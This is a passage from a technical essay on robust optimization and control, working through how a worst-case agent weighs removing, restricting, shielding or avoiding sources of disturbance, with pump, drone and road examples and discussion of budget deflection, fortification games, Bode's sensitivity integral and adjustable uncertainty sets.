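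Nohadani and Sharma prove that the shadow price of an upper limit is at most the disturbance's weight in the constraint, if those weights and the coefficients of the other limits are nonnegative. It can be much lower. On the route A–C–B, a full deviation on C–B adds 32, but the shadow price of its limit is only 16.5, because the adversary moves any budget it can't use there to the other road, where a full deviation adds 15.5. Tightening the limit by 0.8 therefore saves 0.8 × 16.5 = 13.2, the difference between 127 and 113.8 in the earlier table.

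Dual prices describe the effect of small changes in a limit, but removing a source is a large change. Even for small changes, they require assumptions. *Is Noisy Data a Blessing in Disguise?* (2025) proves a comparable result for the radius of an ambiguity set, assuming that the optimal solution is unique and that its multiplier varies continuously at that radius. For larger changes, the direction of the error depends on the set. If the limits are linear and the cost is linear in the disturbances, the dual price never falls as a limit tightens, so the initial price cannot overstate the value of removal. In the road network as a whole, the price of the limit on C–B is zero at first and 24 once $\kappa$ is below 0.285. With other sets the price can fall, as it does in the regulator when the two sources cannot act together.

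### Sources that add and sources that act one at a time

Suppose the agent can make a single payment of 25 to remove the first source before the run begins. The best choice depends on whether the two sources can push in the same period. They can if they are, for example, two pumps with separate power supplies, in which case their effects add up, but not if they are two pumps on a shared supply that can run only one at a time. The worst-case totals over ten periods, before any payment for removal, are as follows.

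| Sources removed | Worst total if disturbances add | Saving | Worst total if only one acts per period | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | – | 50 | – |
| First (range 5) | 30 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Second (range 3) | 50 | 30 | 50 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 80 | 0 | 50 |

If the disturbances add, removing the first source brings the total to 25 + 30 = 55, below 80, so the agent removes it. If only one source can act at a time, removing the first still gives 55, but keeping it gives 50, so the agent leaves it alone. Removing only the second source would not lower the worst case here, because the adversary would still choose the first.

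Removing a source therefore improves a worst-case objective only if that source affects the worst case. Even if the second pump ran every day and caused most of the observed deviations, removing it would not improve the objective as long as the first pump could do more harm.

But this protection lasts only until the larger source is removed. Once the first pump is gone, the second determines the worst case, and removing it is worth 30. If only one source acts at a time, removing the first pump alone is worth 20, removing the second alone is worth 0, and removing both is worth 50. If each removal cost 24, an agent that considered the sources separately would remove neither, even though removing both would cost 48 and save 50.

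In the one-at-a-time case, extrapolating from a dual price can overstate the saving from removing a source. While the first source's range is above 3, each unit of it adds 10 to the ten-period total. Applying that price to all five units gives a saving of 50, but the true saving is 20, because below 3 the second source determines the worst case and the price drops to zero. (At exactly 3 there is no single price.) If the agent could buy reductions at 5 per unit instead of paying 25 for complete removal, it would spend 10 to cut the range from 5 to 3 and stop there, for a total of 40 including that spending.

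Knowing that the sources can't act together lowers the guaranteed total from 80 to 50 without any action on either source. *The Benefit of Uncertainty Coupling in Robust and Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2023) studies gains from linking uncertainties. It calculates shrinkage factors from the sets alone and uses them to infer how much the objective could improve. If removing a source would take substantial resources, an agent may find it easier to check first whether the baseline set contains combinations that cannot happen.

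With a budgeted set, acting on a source can lower the worst-case cost for a more doubtful reason. Ley and colleagues give an example with two options that cost $3 + 4u_1$ and $1 + 4u_2$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to at most 1. The agent picks the cheaper option after seeing both costs. If the agent does nothing else, the adversary sets $u_1 = 0.25$ and $u_2 = 0.75$, and both options cost 4. The agent can also pay 0.5 to fix $u_1$ at 0.5. This uses up half of the adversary's budget, so $u_2$ can be at most 0.5 and the second option costs at most 3. The worst-case total falls from 4 to 3.5, even though the agent paid to fix the cost of an option it never uses.

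Ley and colleagues call this budget deflection. They consider it realistic when the budget belongs to a real opponent, but a modeling artifact when the uncertainty comes from random events. When a contractor fixes the price of timber, for example, steel does not become less likely to get expensive. The effect cannot occur in their model if a payment only lowers the top of an interval, because the nested-set argument then implies that the agent's best total stays the same or rises.

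### Longer horizons

The agent incurs the cost of removal once but benefits in every later period. When the disturbances add, removing the first source saves 5 per period, or $5N$ over $N$ periods. If removal costs 25, the agent breaks even at 5 periods and gains after that. When only one source can act at a time, removal saves 2 per period, so the run must last at least 13 periods for the agent to gain. An agent that receives the offer partway through should count only the remaining periods. With four of the ten periods left, removal would save at most 20, so the agent would decline.

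Models of indefinite runs usually discount the future. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives an introduction to sequential decisions in which the probabilities of moving between states are themselves uncertain. Most of it uses a discounted total, in which an outcome $t$ periods ahead counts for $\beta^t$ of its value, with $\beta$ below 1. For the regulator, the saving from removal over an endless run is then

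$$5\,(1 + \beta + \beta^2 + \cdots) = \frac{5}{1-\beta},$$

which exceeds 25 when $\beta$ is above 0.8. With one source acting at a time, $\beta$ must be above 0.92. The more weight the agent gives to the future, the more it will pay now.

This part of the argument relies on assumptions that the nested-set theorem does not supply. One is that removal lasts. If the source returned after four periods, the agent would save only 20, which is less than the payment of 25. Another is that the source could do new harm in every period. If the pushes are constant but unknown, as in the learning example of the first section, all the damage comes in the first period. Removal then lowers the worst total from 8 to 3 over any horizon, so the saving of 5 never covers the payment.

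In an intermediate case, the first source can act in only two periods of the run, though nobody knows which. If the disturbances add, removing it saves 10, however long the run is. A longer run favours removal only to the extent that it gives the source more opportunities to cause damage.

### A hard limit on the state

In the examples so far, the agent could always accept a larger deviation instead of paying. Suppose that $|s|$ must never exceed 7, perhaps because the tank overflows at that level. When the disturbances add, the largest push is 8, so no controller can guarantee the limit. By convention, the worst-case cost of an impossible requirement is infinite. The agent will therefore pay any finite price for a set that makes the limit achievable. If the only way to do that is to remove the first source, the agent will remove it whether the price is 25 or 25 million.

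The limit alone justifies only the lowest-cost reduction that satisfies it. The two ranges must add up to no more than 7, so cutting either by one unit is enough. Suppose a damper can do this at a cost of 4. The agent's total is then 4 + 70 = 74. Removal at a cost of 25 is still better, with a total of 55, but now because it makes the deviations smaller. Once the damper is available, the agent will accept a cost of at most 44 for removal. If only one source can act at a time, the largest push is 5, so the limit is never exceeded and adds nothing to the case for removal.

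How much the set must shrink also depends on the strength of the controller. Trodden, Maestre and Ishii (2025), in *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances*, derive formulas for a disturbance size above which no policy can keep a linear system within its limits indefinitely. If the regulator's input can be no larger than 6 in either direction, their formula gives a threshold of 6 for the combined push. A steady push of more than 6 adds more each period than the controller can remove, so the state eventually passes 7. The agent now needs to cut two units from the ranges instead of one. Over ten periods starting from zero, a push of up to 6.1 is tolerable, so operating indefinitely again requires a slightly smaller set.

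Trodden and colleagues find that the threshold for an unstable system depends on the strength of the input and the rate of growth, not on the width of the permitted range. If deviations in the regulator grew by 20 per cent per period on their own, the threshold would fall to 6/1.2 = 5, and raising the overflow level from 7 to 20 would not change it. An agent in this position has to strengthen its controller, slow the growth or reduce the disturbance. The formulas give sufficient conditions for failure in general, but for a one-variable system like this one, a direct calculation confirms that the threshold is exact.

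The unlimited willingness to pay comes from treating the limit as absolute, which many models don't do. Zhang and colleagues relax the power-balance requirement in part of their algorithm and attach a large penalty to violations, so that the problem always has a finite answer. If exceeding 7 cost the regulator 100 per unit in each period, the baseline total would be 80 + 1,000 = 1,080. Removing the first source would then be worth 1,050, so a removal costing 2,000 would no longer be acceptable.

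### Favourable outcomes earn no credit

A worst-case agent may remove a source of disturbance that benefits it on average. For example, a source might add 10 to the agent's payoff with probability 0.9 and subtract 5 with probability 0.1, for an average of +8.5. Removing the source improves the worst outcome from −5 to 0, so a worst-case agent will give up any amount of payoff below 5 to remove it. An agent that maximized expected payoff or minimized maximum regret would keep it.

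This result does not depend on the probabilities or on the value of the good outcome. The good outcome could be worth 1,000 and the bad one could have a probability of one in a million, and the agent would still pay up to 5. The result does depend on the designer including the bad outcome in the uncertainty set, and on the worst case improving when the mixed source is removed. It would not improve if the agent also faced a separate hazard of −6 that could never occur together with this loss.

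The agent may have options besides keeping or removing the source. Suppose it could block only the bad outcome, so that the source gave 10 or 0. The worst case would be 0, the same as after removal. If both options cost the same, the agent would be indifferent between them. If removal cost slightly less, the agent would remove the source and lose the possible +10 as well. The road example from Bomze and Gabl has the same kind of tie. After the investments, three choices have a worst case of 4, with best cases of 3, 2 and 1, and a traveller who considers only the worst case has no reason to prefer one over another. Bomze and Gabl propose adding secondary preferences, such as one for a better best case.

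*Pareto Adaptive Robust Optimality via a Fourier-Motzkin Elimination Lens* (2020) develops a more general tie-breaker. It accepts a worst-case optimal solution only if no alternative does better in some scenario without doing worse in another. In its facility location experiments, such solutions performed significantly better outside the worst case. For the mixed source, the rule selects blocking over removal when the two cost the same, because blocking preserves the +10 and is never worse. The rule does not prevent removal when the only options are to keep the source or remove it, because their worst cases differ by 5 and so are not tied.

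## Choosing between avoiding, shielding, restricting and removing a source

Removing a source of disturbance is rarely the only way to shrink an uncertainty set. An airport that has trouble with birds can avoid them by scheduling flights outside the hours when flocks cross the runway. It can shield flights from them by asking airlines to use aircraft whose engines survive a strike. It can also restrict the birds by putting nets over nearby ponds so that fewer come, or remove them by shooting them.

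In the regulator example, the operator could avoid a source, shield against it, restrict it or remove it. Suppose the first source is a pump feeding a tank, its pushes add to those of the second source, and the operator can choose one of these measures before the run begins.

| Measure | Largest push from the pump that still reaches the tank | Cost | Worst total, 10 periods | Worst total, $N$ periods |
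|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0 | 80 | $8N$ |
| Avoid: connect the tank to another pipe | 0 | 30 | 60 | $30 + 3N$ |
| Shield: put a buffer vessel in between | 2 | 15 | 65 | $15 + 5N$ |
| Restrict: fit a governor to the pump | 1 | 1 per period | 50 | $5N$ |
| Remove: scrap the pump | 0 | 25 | 55 | $25 + 3N$ |

Over ten periods the agent fits the governor. Only the cost and the remaining push affect this choice. Scrapping the pump ranks above rerouting the pipe because it costs 5 less, and if the two costs were swapped, the agent would reroute.

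### When removal comes out ahead

Removal wins partly because of its price and partly because it is permanent. The operator pays for scrapping once, whereas the governor needs upkeep in every period, so removal has the lower total cost in any run of 13 periods or more. Even if the governor stopped every push, its upkeep alone would make it cost more than removal in a run longer than 25 periods.

Vaccination shields people from a disease, but each new generation needs it again. *The cost-effectiveness of an eradication programme in the end game*, a study of guinea worm disease, quotes a definition of eradication as a permanent reduction to zero, after which "intervention measures are no longer needed". It cites an estimate that the eradication of smallpox, declared in 1980, saves industrialised countries about $350 million a year in vaccination costs alone. The estimate does not consider a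 worst case, but a recurring cost favours removal whether the objective is to reduce ordinary costs or worst-case costs.

Removal has this advantage only if it lasts. An airport that shoots gulls while a rubbish tip next door stays open will soon have new gulls, so shooting becomes a recurring cost, like the governor's upkeep. Closing the tip may cost more at first but less over ten years.

The agent may also need a remedy that stops the pump's disturbance completely. Suppose that the tank overflows whenever the deviation exceeds 3. The second source alone can push the deviation to 3, so nothing from the pump may reach the tank. The combined push is still 4 with the governor and 5 with the buffer, so neither is enough, whatever it costs. Rerouting and scrapping would both work, and scrapping costs less. If there is no other pipe, scrapping is the only remedy, and the agent will pay any finite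 price for it.

### Harm to the source

Scrapping the pump may hurt a neighbour who also depends on it. This harm affects the agent's choice only if the designer includes it as a cost $h(x)$:

$$\min_{x}\;\Big[\,c(x) + h(x) + \max_{w \in U(x)} f(x,w)\,\Big].$$

If the neighbour loses 10 when the pump is removed, the cost of removal rises from 25 to 35, and rerouting becomes the better way to eliminate the pump's pushes. Any loss above 5 has this effect, however long the run, because the two measures leave the same disturbance and differ only in cost.

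The penalty works this well because the other pipe exists. Without that pipe, the agent compares removal at $35 + 3N$ with the governor at $5N$, and removes the pump in any run of 18 periods or more. A penalty of 100 raises that threshold to 63 periods. A one-off penalty of any size fails if the run is long enough, because the benefit of removal grows with its length. A charge of 2 or more for each period in which the neighbour goes without the pump would prevent removal however long the run. But if the tank overflows at 3 and there is no other pipe, no finite charge prevents removal.

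To write harm into the cost, the designer has to estimate how large the harm is, decide whether it continues over time, and check what else the agent could do.

### Paying to narrow an interval

An agent that restricts a source must choose how much to restrict it, from slightly to almost completely. Ley and colleagues model this choice as controllable uncertainty. Each uncertain parameter starts in a known interval, and the agent can spend resources to shrink the interval around a hedging point, the value the parameter takes if the agent eliminates its uncertainty completely. For example, an importer who expects a bill of between 3 and 7, depending on exchange rates, may be able to fix it today at 5.

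To compare parameters, Ley and colleagues rescale each interval to run from 0 to 1. Let $b$ be the hedging point on this scale, $x$ the amount of effort that the agent buys, and $\phi(x)$ the share of the uncertainty that this effort eliminates. The interval becomes

$$\big[\,b\,\phi(x),\;\; 1-(1-b)\,\phi(x)\,\big].$$

For the importer, $b = 0.5$. If the effort eliminates half the uncertainty, the interval runs from 0.25 to 0.75, which is a bill of between 4 and 6. The lower end has risen as well as the upper end falling, so the importer has given up the chance of paying only 3. (The full model allows a different $\phi$ for each end.)

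For the pump, the hedging point is a push of zero, in the middle of its range, and $\phi = 1$ is removal. If each unit of effort costs $p$, the regulator's worst total over ten periods is

$$p\,x + 80 - 50\,\phi(x).$$

Ley and colleagues give three examples of how the effect may depend on effort.

| Effect | $\phi(x)$ | Best choice for the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | $x$, up to a maximum of 1 | Remove if $p < 50$, otherwise do nothing |
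| Diminishing | $x/(x+1)$ | Restrict partially if $p < 50$, otherwise do nothing |
| All-or-nothing | 0 below $x = 1$, then 1 | Remove if $p < 50$, otherwise do nothing |

With a proportional effect, each unit of effort saves 50 until the source is gone. The agent therefore removes the source completely if the price per unit of effort, $p$, is below 50, and makes no effort if it is above 50. At $p = 50$, it is indifferent. An all-or-nothing effect leads to the same decision because smaller amounts of effort achieve nothing.

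A diminishing effect leads to partial restriction. The saving from a little more effort is $50/(x+1)^2$ per unit, and the agent stops when this equals $p$, at

$$x = \sqrt{50/p} - 1.$$

At a price of 2, it buys 4 units of effort for 8. The pump's range falls from 5 to 1, and the worst total is 48. More effort would reduce the range further, but no finite amount would reduce it to zero. Ley and colleagues point out that if such effort were free and unlimited, no amount would be best, because a little more would always help.

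If the agent can also scrap the pump for 25, doing so costs 55 in total over ten periods, so partial restriction is better at 48. Over $N$ periods, the best restriction costs $3N + 2\sqrt{10N} - 2$ in total, and scrapping costs $25 + 3N$. Restriction is therefore better up to 18 periods, and scrapping is better from 19 on. In a longer run the agent would restrict the pump more tightly, but each further reduction costs more than the last, and eventually scrapping the pump is cheaper.

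These results assume that the pushes add together. If only one source can act at a time, even a proportional effect can lead to partial restriction, as in the previous section.

### The cost of the last few cases

Ley and colleagues show that a diminishing effect at a constant price is equivalent to a proportional effect at a rising price, provided that more effort always has more effect. In the regulator, at a price of 2 per unit of effort, eliminating 80 per cent of the pump's range costs 8, eliminating 90 per cent costs 18 and eliminating 99 per cent costs 198.

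Disease programmes face costs of this kind. *The economics of malaria control and elimination*, a systematic review, describes the rising cost of finding and treating the last cases as one of the strongest arguments against elimination. It compares this with polio, for which doctors had diagnosed 27 wild cases in the year of writing. Eradicating polio would cost a further $1.5 billion, or about $0.5 billion a year, which is roughly $18 million per case averted.

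That figure counts only the current cases as the benefit, and on that basis a health ministry would stop short of eradication. But a virus that survives in 27 people can spread widely again if vaccination lapses, so the worst case may hardly improve until the last case is gone. The cost of reducing polio then follows the diminishing pattern, while the effect on the worst case is closer to all-or-nothing. A worst-case planner in this position would either keep paying for control indefinitely or pay for complete eradication. The review also estimates that eradication will have saved at least $40–50 billion between 1988 and 2035, although that covers the whole programme, not just its final step.

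### Paying for a parameter that the plan never uses

An agent would normally restrict the sources that affect its plan. Budget deflection, mentioned in the previous section, is an exception. In that example from Ley and colleagues, the agent takes the cheaper of two options, which cost $3 + 4u_1$ and $1 + 4u_2$, and the adversary has a budget of 1. The hedging points for $u_1$ and $u_2$ are both 0.5. Fixing $u_1$ at that point costs 0.5, and fixing $u_2$ there costs 1.

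| Payment | Worst $(u_1, u_2)$ | Option 1 | Option 2 | Payment plus cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.25, 0.75) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Fix $u_1$ | (0.5, 0.5) | 5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Fix $u_2$ | (0.5, 0.5) | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Fix both | (0.5, 0.5) | 5 | 3 | 4.5 |

Every payment leads the agent to take option 2 at a cost of 3. Fixing $u_2$ does this directly, but the saving of 1 only covers the price. Fixing $u_1$ is cheaper and works indirectly, by tying up half of the adversary's budget.

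Partial effort can be worse than none, even though the effect of effort in this example is proportional. The adversary already puts 0.25 on $u_1$ when the agent makes no effort, so raising the lower limit of $u_1$ to 0.25 doesn't change the adversary's choice. It does add 0.25 to the agent's total, bringing it to 4.25. The agent gains only if it imposes more than two-thirds of the full restriction.

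An earlier version of the paper by Ley and colleagues has a starker example. A traveller must take a direct road whose cost lies between 0 and 3. A second road with the same cost range leads to a dead end. The adversary has enough budget to raise one road to its maximum, so the traveller faces a cost of 3. Paying 2 would fix the direct road at 0. Paying 1 would fix the dead-end road at 3, which uses up the adversary's whole budget and so also leaves the direct road at 0. The second option is cheaper, so the traveller's best choice is to fix the dead-end road at its maximum cost, even though they will never use it.

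As the previous section noted, deflection makes sense if the budget belongs to a real opponent but is an artefact if the uncertainty comes from random events. A general may pay for a decoy that the enemy is certain to bomb, and those bombs can't fall anywhere else. (The model keeps the budget fixed, whereas a real enemy might respond by building more bombs.)

When a budgeted set describes random events, an agent may have an incentive to interfere with a source that has no bearing on its plan, because doing so improves the calculated worst case even though the real one stays the same. The same can happen with other sets that link the parameters, such as ellipsoids, but not with a box, where the value of one parameter places no limit on the others.

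Deflection cannot occur if a payment only lowers the top of an interval. In the proof by Ley and colleagues, the adversary leaves the unused parameter at zero, so the payment is wasted. In the example, if paying 0.5 only capped $u_1$ at 0.5, the adversary would still choose 0.25 and 0.75, and the agent's total after paying would be 4.5. The agent's best total would go back up to 4, so the whole saving of 0.5 came from deflection.

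Deflection also disappears in the paper's second model, in which the agent pays before it knows the hedging points. A drug company, for example, learns what a compound is worth only after it has invested in trials. The adversary sets the hedging points after the agent has paid. It can choose zero for any parameter that the plan doesn't use, so fixing that parameter takes nothing from the adversary's budget.

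### Fortification and interdiction games

Researchers who study deliberate attacks use models with the same structure. Leitner and colleagues study fortification games, in which a defender protects some assets before an attack. Removing the protection step gives an interdiction game. Leitner and colleagues list military operations, power grids and the design of networks that survive damage among the applications. According to *On the completeness of several fortification-interdiction games in the Polynomial Hierarchy* (2024), researchers can add a fortification step to virtually any interdiction problem.

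In controllable uncertainty with known hedging points, the problem that remains once the agent has made its payments is an interdiction game in which the attacker can raise costs by any amount within its budget. Ley and colleagues note that if the payments are all-or-nothing, the whole problem is a fortification game with yes-or-no protection and attacks of variable strength.

Fortification is a form of shielding, because the attacker keeps its full budget and loses only some of its targets. A fortified asset has a hedging point of zero damage, so protecting it uses up none of the attacker's budget and deflection cannot occur. Suppose the agent in the two-option example could fix $u_1$ at 0 instead of 0.5. Option 1 would then always cost 3, and the adversary's best response would be to make option 2 cost at least as much. Before the payment for fixing $u_1$, the worst case would be 3, the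 same as with deflection, but the agent would have paid for an option that it can use.

Because the attacker can turn to another target, shielding may achieve little until it is almost complete. If an attacker can destroy any one of a hundred equally valuable depots, fortifying 99 of them doesn't improve the worst case. The defender must either fortify all hundred or remove the attacker. In the games that Leitner and colleagues study, the defender has a fortification budget but no way to act on the attacker, so these games can't be used to compare the two options. With many separate targets, a defender who plans for the worst case and has both options would choose removal unless it cost more than fortifying every target.

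Shielding does better when the targets are connected. *On the completeness of several fortification-interdiction games in the Polynomial Hierarchy* describes a game in which the attacker infects some points of a network with a virus that spreads along the links. The defender vaccinates some points before the attack and quarantines others after it. If a hundred computers form a chain and the attacker can infect one, vaccinating a computer near the middle reduces the largest possible outbreak from 100 to 50 before any quarantine.

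## Shrinking or enlarging the set in feedback systems

Feedback lowered the regulator's worst ten-period total from 440 to 80 without changing either source of disturbance. For linear systems, a theorem that goes back to the engineer Hendrik Bode rules out a better feedback rule that would lower the total further and make governors, buffers and scrapping unnecessary.

### Why feedback cannot replace removal

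A disturbance may be steady, vary slowly or reverse direction every period, and feedback copes better with some of these patterns than with others. Engineers sort them by frequency. The sensitivity $|S|$ at a given frequency is the size of the deviation with feedback divided by its size without feedback. Below 1, the controller suppresses disturbances of that frequency, and above 1 it amplifies them. For a controller that acts at regular intervals, Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, derive

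$$\int_0^{2\pi} \ln\left|S(e^{j\omega})\right| d\omega \;=\; 2\pi \sum_i \ln|p_i|.$$

Each $p_i$ is a factor, greater than 1 in magnitude, by which some deviation would grow every period without control. If no deviation grows on its own, the right-hand side is zero, and the total suppression at some frequencies equals the total amplification at others on a logarithmic scale. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing a waterbed down in one place raises it in another.

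The trade-off appears in the regulator when its controller corrects more strongly than $u = -s$. The table gives the size of the deviation once it has settled into a pattern.

| Pushes | No control | $u = -s$ | $u = -1.5s$ | $u = -s$, first source removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, always in one direction | Grows by 8 each period | 8 | 5.3 | 3 |
| Alternating in direction | Switches between 8 and 0 | 8 | 16 | 3 |

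The stronger rule is designed to overshoot zero. A steady push must first undo the overshoot, so the system ends up only 5.3 from zero. An alternating push goes in the same direction as the overshoot and adds to it. Even $u = -s$ does worse than no control against alternating pushes, which would otherwise cancel each other every second period.

As the H-infinity example showed, $u = -s$ keeps the deviation equal to the push, and no controller can guarantee a smaller deviation. Bode's integral implies that any linear rule that does better at some frequencies must do worse at others, and the adversary will choose one of those worse frequencies.

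Removing the first source reduces the deviation to 3 in both rows. Feedback multiplies the disturbance by a factor that depends on frequency, while removal shrinks the disturbance itself, and the integral does not limit how much it can shrink.

The theorem holds only if the system is linear, its behaviour does not change over time, the controlled system is stable, and the controller reacts at least one period late. Emami-Naeini and de Roover state the result for a class of loops that includes immediate reactions, but their proof works only with the delay. The limit does not apply to the upstream gauge described earlier, because it measures a push before the push arrives. The limit is tighter when deviations grow on their own. If deviations in the regulator grew by 20 per cent per period, the geometric mean of the sensitivity across frequencies would be 1.2 instead of 1.

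A companion paper on continuous time by Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), also titled *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, adds the further condition that suppression and amplification balance only if the loop's response falls off quickly enough at high frequencies, meaning it has at least two more poles than zeros. In one of their examples, which has only one more pole than zeros, the controller suppresses more than it amplifies. Even where the balance holds, a designer could in principle spread the amplification thinly over an unlimited range of high frequencies, but Emami-Naeini and de Roover note that this takes excessive bandwidth and is rarely practical. It isn't possible with a controller that acts at fixed intervals, because its range of frequencies is finite.

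### Disturbances that depend on the state and the input

Feedback can do more if the size of the disturbance depends on what the system is doing. A truck on a rough track receives larger jolts the faster it goes, and a boat rolls more the closer it passes to a ferry. The disturbance set $W(s,u)$ then depends on the state $s$ and the input $u$, so the controller can shrink it by slowing down or keeping away, as a robot may do near people.

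Model predictive control is a natural setting for such sets. At each step the controller plans several periods ahead, carries out the first part of the plan, and plans again from the new state. The robust version requires the plan to respect the system's limits for every disturbance in the set. When the set is $W(s,u)$, a plan to move slowly or stay at a distance faces smaller disturbances, which makes the limits easier to satisfy and favors that plan.

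Suppose the regulator is a drone that should hover directly above a chimney. The first source is the plume, which is strongest in the centre. If the controller places the drone at a distance $m$ from the centre, the plume can push it by at most $5 - 2|m|$, and not at all beyond 2.5. The second source is the wind, with its usual range of 3. The worst cost of a period is then

$$|m| + (5 - 2|m|) + 3 = 8 - |m| \qquad \text{for } |m| \le 2.5.$$

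The controller holds the drone 2.5 off centre, where the plume has no effect, and the worst-case cost falls from 8 to 5.5. It gives up accuracy in every period to avoid a larger disturbance. This is worthwhile only because the plume weakens by two units for each unit of distance. If it weakened by less than one unit, the controller would stay above the chimney.

Over ten periods, the worst total is 55 whether the drone keeps away or removes the first source at a cost of 25. Keeping away gives a lower total than removal in a shorter run and a higher one in a longer run, because the drone's distance adds to the total in every period. The drone can also meet the hard limit of 7 from an earlier example by moving only 1 off centre, because this cuts the plume to 3, and 1 + 3 + 3 = 7.

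Slowing down works through the input in the same way. If a truck drives at half speed, its largest jolt may halve while its journey takes twice as long. A worst-case controller slows down until the harm from a little more delay would equal the benefit of smaller jolts.

These problems are usually harder to solve than the drone's because the adversary's earlier pushes move the state, which determines what the adversary can do next. The drone problem doesn't have this complication because the controller can return the drone to any position without penalty before each push.

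### Choosing the set together with the controller

In the examples so far, the agent gains by making the set smaller. Zhang, Kamgarpour and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Optimal Control with Adjustable Uncertainty Sets*, study controllers that choose their own disturbance set but gain by making it larger. They take a linear system with limits on its states and inputs and solve

$$\min_{\pi,\,W}\;\Big[\max_{w \in W} J(\pi, w) \;-\; \lambda\,\rho(W)\Big],$$

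where $J$ is the operating cost, $\rho(W)$ measures the size of the set and $\lambda$ is the reward per unit of size. The policy must keep the system within its limits for every disturbance in the chosen $W$. Without that requirement, the agent could claim the reward for a set that it couldn't handle.

Zhang and colleagues give three reasons why no computer can solve the problem in this form. The set could have any shape, the limits must hold for infinitely many disturbances, and the policy could be any function of past disturbances. They deal with the shape by starting from a fixed set, which they call a primitive set, and letting the agent scale, rotate or shift it. For the regulator, let $r$ be the range that the agent chooses for the first source. The combined push is then

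$$w(t) = r\,\sigma_1(t) + 3\,\sigma_2(t), \qquad |\sigma_1(t)| \le 1,\quad |\sigma_2(t)| \le 1.$$

The set no longer changes, and the decision $r$ appears only in the equation for the disturbance, as in Nohadani and Sharma's faster formulation of the road problem. Boxes, ellipsoids and polytopes with a given number of corners can all be written this way.

They deal with the policy by allowing only affine rules, in which each input is a constant plus a weighted sum of the $\sigma$ values so far. The regulator's usual rule has this form. Starting from zero, $u = -s$ cancels the previous push, so

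$$u(t) = -r\,\sigma_1(t-1) - 3\,\sigma_2(t-1).$$

If the rule used $w$ instead of $\sigma$, its weights would multiply $r$, and this product of two unknowns would make the problem non-convex. With weights on $\sigma$, the agent chooses the weights and $r$ separately, and every limit on the state or input stays linear in both. Duality then replaces the infinitely many conditions with a finite number. If the measure of size is also suitable, the result is a convex problem that standard software solves quickly.

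These simplifications may exclude a better policy or set. In a two-dimensional test, Zhang and colleagues looked for the largest set that a system could tolerate for one step. The best rectangle aligned with the axes had 42 per cent of the greatest possible area, the ellipse they found had 83 per cent, and a polytope with 30 corners had all of it.

In the two-dimensional test, a larger $W$ means that the system could withstand more disturbance, and computing $W$ doesn't affect which disturbances occur. In the paper's main application, a larger $W$ is an offer to accept a wider range of disturbances from someone else, who will then cause them.

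### Payment for tolerated disturbance

In that application, an office building sells reserves to the electricity grid. Supply and demand must match at all times, so the grid operator pays some customers to raise or lower their consumption on request. A building manager who offers a capacity of $Y$ for an hour must be able to follow any request between $-Y$ and $Y$ while keeping the rooms comfortable. The requests are the disturbance, and the manager receives $\lambda Y$ for accepting them.

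To cut consumption by $Y$, the building must already be using at least $Y$, which costs $c\,Y$ at an electricity price of $c$. The manager therefore offers capacity only in hours when the reward $\lambda$ exceeds $c$. Zhang and colleagues simulated a one-room model over 24 hours, keeping the temperature between 21 and 25 °C. Four inputs represented real Swiss-style heating and cooling equipment. Capacity dropped to zero whenever the electricity price rose above the reward. For most rewards, the building offered more at weekends, when electricity was generally cheaper. If the grid operator also accepted one-sided offers, the manager could offer to increase consumption even in expensive hours, because that doesn't require using more electricity beforehand.

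In this case, the affine rules were optimal for horizons of up to eight hours, and the loss for longer ones was below 0.71 per cent. The 24-hour problem took less than 0.3 seconds to solve. But the simulation assumes perfect forecasts of the weather and the number of people in the building. It therefore leaves out disturbances such as unpredictable sunshine, which the manager, who is paid for tolerating the grid's requests, would earn nothing by tolerating.

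A payment has the same effect on the regulator. Suppose that someone pays the agent $\lambda$ for each unit of range that the first source keeps over the ten periods, and that the agent can set the range $r$ to anything from 0 to 9 free of charge. The worst total, after the payment, is

$$10(r + 3) - \lambda r = 30 + (10 - \lambda)\,r.$$

| Payment per unit of range | Remove ($r = 0$) | Keep at baseline ($r = 5$) | Enlarge ($r = 9$) |
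|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 80 | 120 |
| 8 | 30 | 40 | 48 |
| 12 | 30 | 20 | 12 |

Each unit of range adds 10 to the worst-case cost. The agent removes the source if it is paid less than 10 per unit of range, widens the range as far as it can if it is paid more, and is indifferent at exactly 10.

A smaller payment is enough to protect the source if removal is expensive. When removal costs 25 and the only alternative is to leave the source alone, the agent compares 55 with $80 - 5\lambda$ and keeps the source at any payment above 5. The agent still needs a payment above 10 to enlarge the range.

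A hard limit on the deviation restricts what the payment can achieve. If the deviation must never exceed 7 and the second source can contribute 3, $r$ can be at most 4. The agent will then cut the range from 5 to 4, however large the payment per unit.

The effect of a payment also depends on what it is for. The building manager has to absorb the requests to be paid, but someone who wants to preserve the pump may pay for its range whether or not its pushes reach the tank. With the measures and costs from the previous section, the agent would fit the governor if there were no payment. At any payment above 2.5 it would reroute the pipe instead, because it would then collect for the pump's full range of 5 while the pushes no longer reached the tank. Paying for the source, rather than for disturbance the system actually absorbs, thus encourages the agent to avoid the source or shield against it.

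*Robust Model Predictive Control with Adjustable Uncertainty Sets* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) applies the same kind of objective to two vehicles, one following the other. The rear vehicle's controller is designed to keep the gap short, which reduces air resistance and so saves energy. The disturbance is the front vehicle's acceleration and braking. The rear controller sends the front vehicle a limit $y$ on both, which the front vehicle stays within, and minimizes the worst-case sum of the gaps minus $\lambda y$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the objective values the front vehicle's freedom to accelerate and brake, and neither vehicle pays the other.

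In simulations with gaps limited to between 10 and 20 metres, a low $\lambda$ kept the average gap short and the front vehicle tightly restricted, and both the gap and the vehicle's freedom increased with $\lambda$. Only the $\lambda$ term in the objective rewards the front vehicle's freedom, so at $\lambda = 0$ allowing more freedom than required does not improve the objective.

Planning a few seconds ahead doesn't guarantee that the control will work indefinitely, as it must. Kim and colleagues therefore require each plan to end in a combination of state and disturbance set from which the system can stay within its limits forever. Part of their guarantee relies on the controller's ability to shrink the disturbance set to zero, which would forbid the front vehicle from accelerating or braking. That works in a simulation, but the guarantee doesn't cover a driver who brakes because there is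 a child on the road.

### Switching power lines during wildfires

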